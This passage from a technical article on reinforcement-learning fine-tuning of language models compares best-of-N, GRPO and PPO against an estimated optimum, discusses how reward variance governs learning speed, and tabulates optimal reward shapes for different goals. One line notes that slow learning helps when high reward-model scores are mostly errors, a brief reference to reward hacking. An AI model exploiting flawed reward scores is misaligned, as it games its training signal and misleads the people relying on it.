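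They also describe an error that comparisons may never reveal. Suppose annotators compare helpful answers only with each other, and refusals only with each other. Adding 10 to the score of every refusal then leaves the fit to the data unchanged, but at β = 1 the tilt multiplies the odds of a refusal over a helpful answer by 22,000. Limiting rewards to a range of 2β would cap that factor at 7.4. Comparing some refusals with helpful answers would fix the cause.

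### How close real methods come

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared three methods with the limit they had estimated, using two tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model had to answer provocative prompts safely, and a 1-billion-parameter model had to summarise Reddit posts. For both GRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), they made 13 training runs on the safety task and 15 on the summaries. The table gives the largest gain in average reward within the KL range of the estimate.

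| Task | Estimated limit | Best-of-N | Best GRPO run | Best PPO run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.764 | 2.722 | 2.117 | 2.084 |
| Summaries | 0.387 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.214 |

These maxima overstate the evidence that best-of-N is almost perfect. The limit was estimated from 10,000 responses per prompt, and at very low β nearly all the weight falls on the best of them. The estimated limit is then close to the average score of the best of 10,000 responses. Best-of-N returns that same average at N = 10,000, the largest value tested. The KL divergence estimated from the reweighted sample also can't exceed log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, and the safety curve stops at 9.14.

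The agreement at lower KL is more convincing, and a simple calculation supports it. With normally distributed scores, best-of-4 achieves 91% of the largest gain possible at its KL divergence, and best-of-100 achieves 93%. The threshold reward with B/β = 2 achieves 81%.

The two training methods reached between 55% and 77% of the limit. Some of that gap arises because a trained model answers in one attempt and has to generalise, while best-of-N searches afresh for every prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured success with the same reward that they optimised, so their results do not show which method gives better answers. But the gap matters for the choice of reward, because the proof that raw utility is best at equal KL applies only to the exact optimum. If training misses a quarter or more of the possible gain, a transformation that makes learning easier could do better than raw utility.

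### Rewards that teach slowly

Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, learn from differences between the rewards of sampled responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these differences by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise an average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

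(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is an average over the training prompts under the starting policy. A thousandfold cut in variance therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. The result applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, because when the variance is low the objective is nearly flat and the policy barely moves.

Razin and colleagues show that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly, and faster with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The second model could, for instance, rank one good response first and reverse the order of all the others. The proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, and the comparison between reward models also assumes that every response has its own parameter. But in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy reward with higher variance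 sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward.

Multiplying every reward by 10 raises the variance a hundredfold without separating good answers from bad ones any better, so Razin and colleagues normalise rewards before comparing them. Changing the shape of the reward, however, can make a real difference. In the five-response example with a range of 2, the threshold reward has a variance of 0.64 under the base policy, compared with 0.28 for the rescaled utility, so it should give a stronger signal at the start of training.

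With B/β = 6, however, only the best response earns a reward, and the base policy produces it 2% of the time. If GRPO samples eight responses per group, 85% of groups contain no rewarded response and so provide no reward signal. The raw utility would still distinguish between the four responses that earn no reward. A provider who wants a high cut-off may therefore do better to start with a low one and raise it as the model improves.

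Saturated rewards have the opposite problem, because they lose their variance as training succeeds. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the reward is the sigmoid of the score minus a reference, the reward variance is about 0.043 when the average score equals the reference, and about 1,500 times smaller when the average is 6 points higher. If training restarted from that higher average, the minimum time would be about 11 times longer, other things being equal. A reference that suits a weak model can therefore leave a strong one with almost no reward variance to learn from. But when the high scores are mostly errors, slow learning is an advantage, as it probably was with Preference As Reward.

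### Which reward is optimal for which goal

The table gives the best delivered reward for each goal and limit. Every row assumes that the method reaches the exact tilt and that the provider's utility, judge or target is correct. If the reward contains β, or the limit is on reward range, the provider also has to know the β the optimiser actually uses.

| Goal | Limit | Optimal delivered reward | Further assumptions |
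|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility, minus β per nat of KL | None | The utility itself | β is the real cost of drift |
| Highest average utility | Average KL over prompts | The utility, with one common β | Utilities are comparable across prompts |
| Highest average utility | KL on each prompt | The utility, with a separate β for each prompt | The provider can set β by prompt |
| Highest average utility | Reward between 0 and B | B above a cut-off equal to the resulting average utility, 0 below it | The provider can estimate the cut-off |
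| Highest average utility | No response more than M times as common | 0 for the top 1/M of responses, minus infinity for the rest | No ties at the cut-off |
| Highest average utility | Chi-squared divergence | β·log(u − t) above a cut-off t, minus infinity below it | The limit rules out giving only top-scoring responses |
| Highest chance of beating a base-policy response | KL | The response's quantile under the base policy | Ties count as half a win |
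| Base policy conditioned on a good response | None | β·log of the probability that the response is good | The probabilities are well calibrated |
| Equal probability for all good answers | None | A constant minus β·log π_ref above a quality cut-off | No bad answer passes the cut-off |
| Answers in proportion to people's preferences | None | β·(Bradley–Terry score − log π_ref) | Each opinion has one wording |
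| Any chosen distribution p | None | β·log(p/π_ref) | The base policy can give every response in p |
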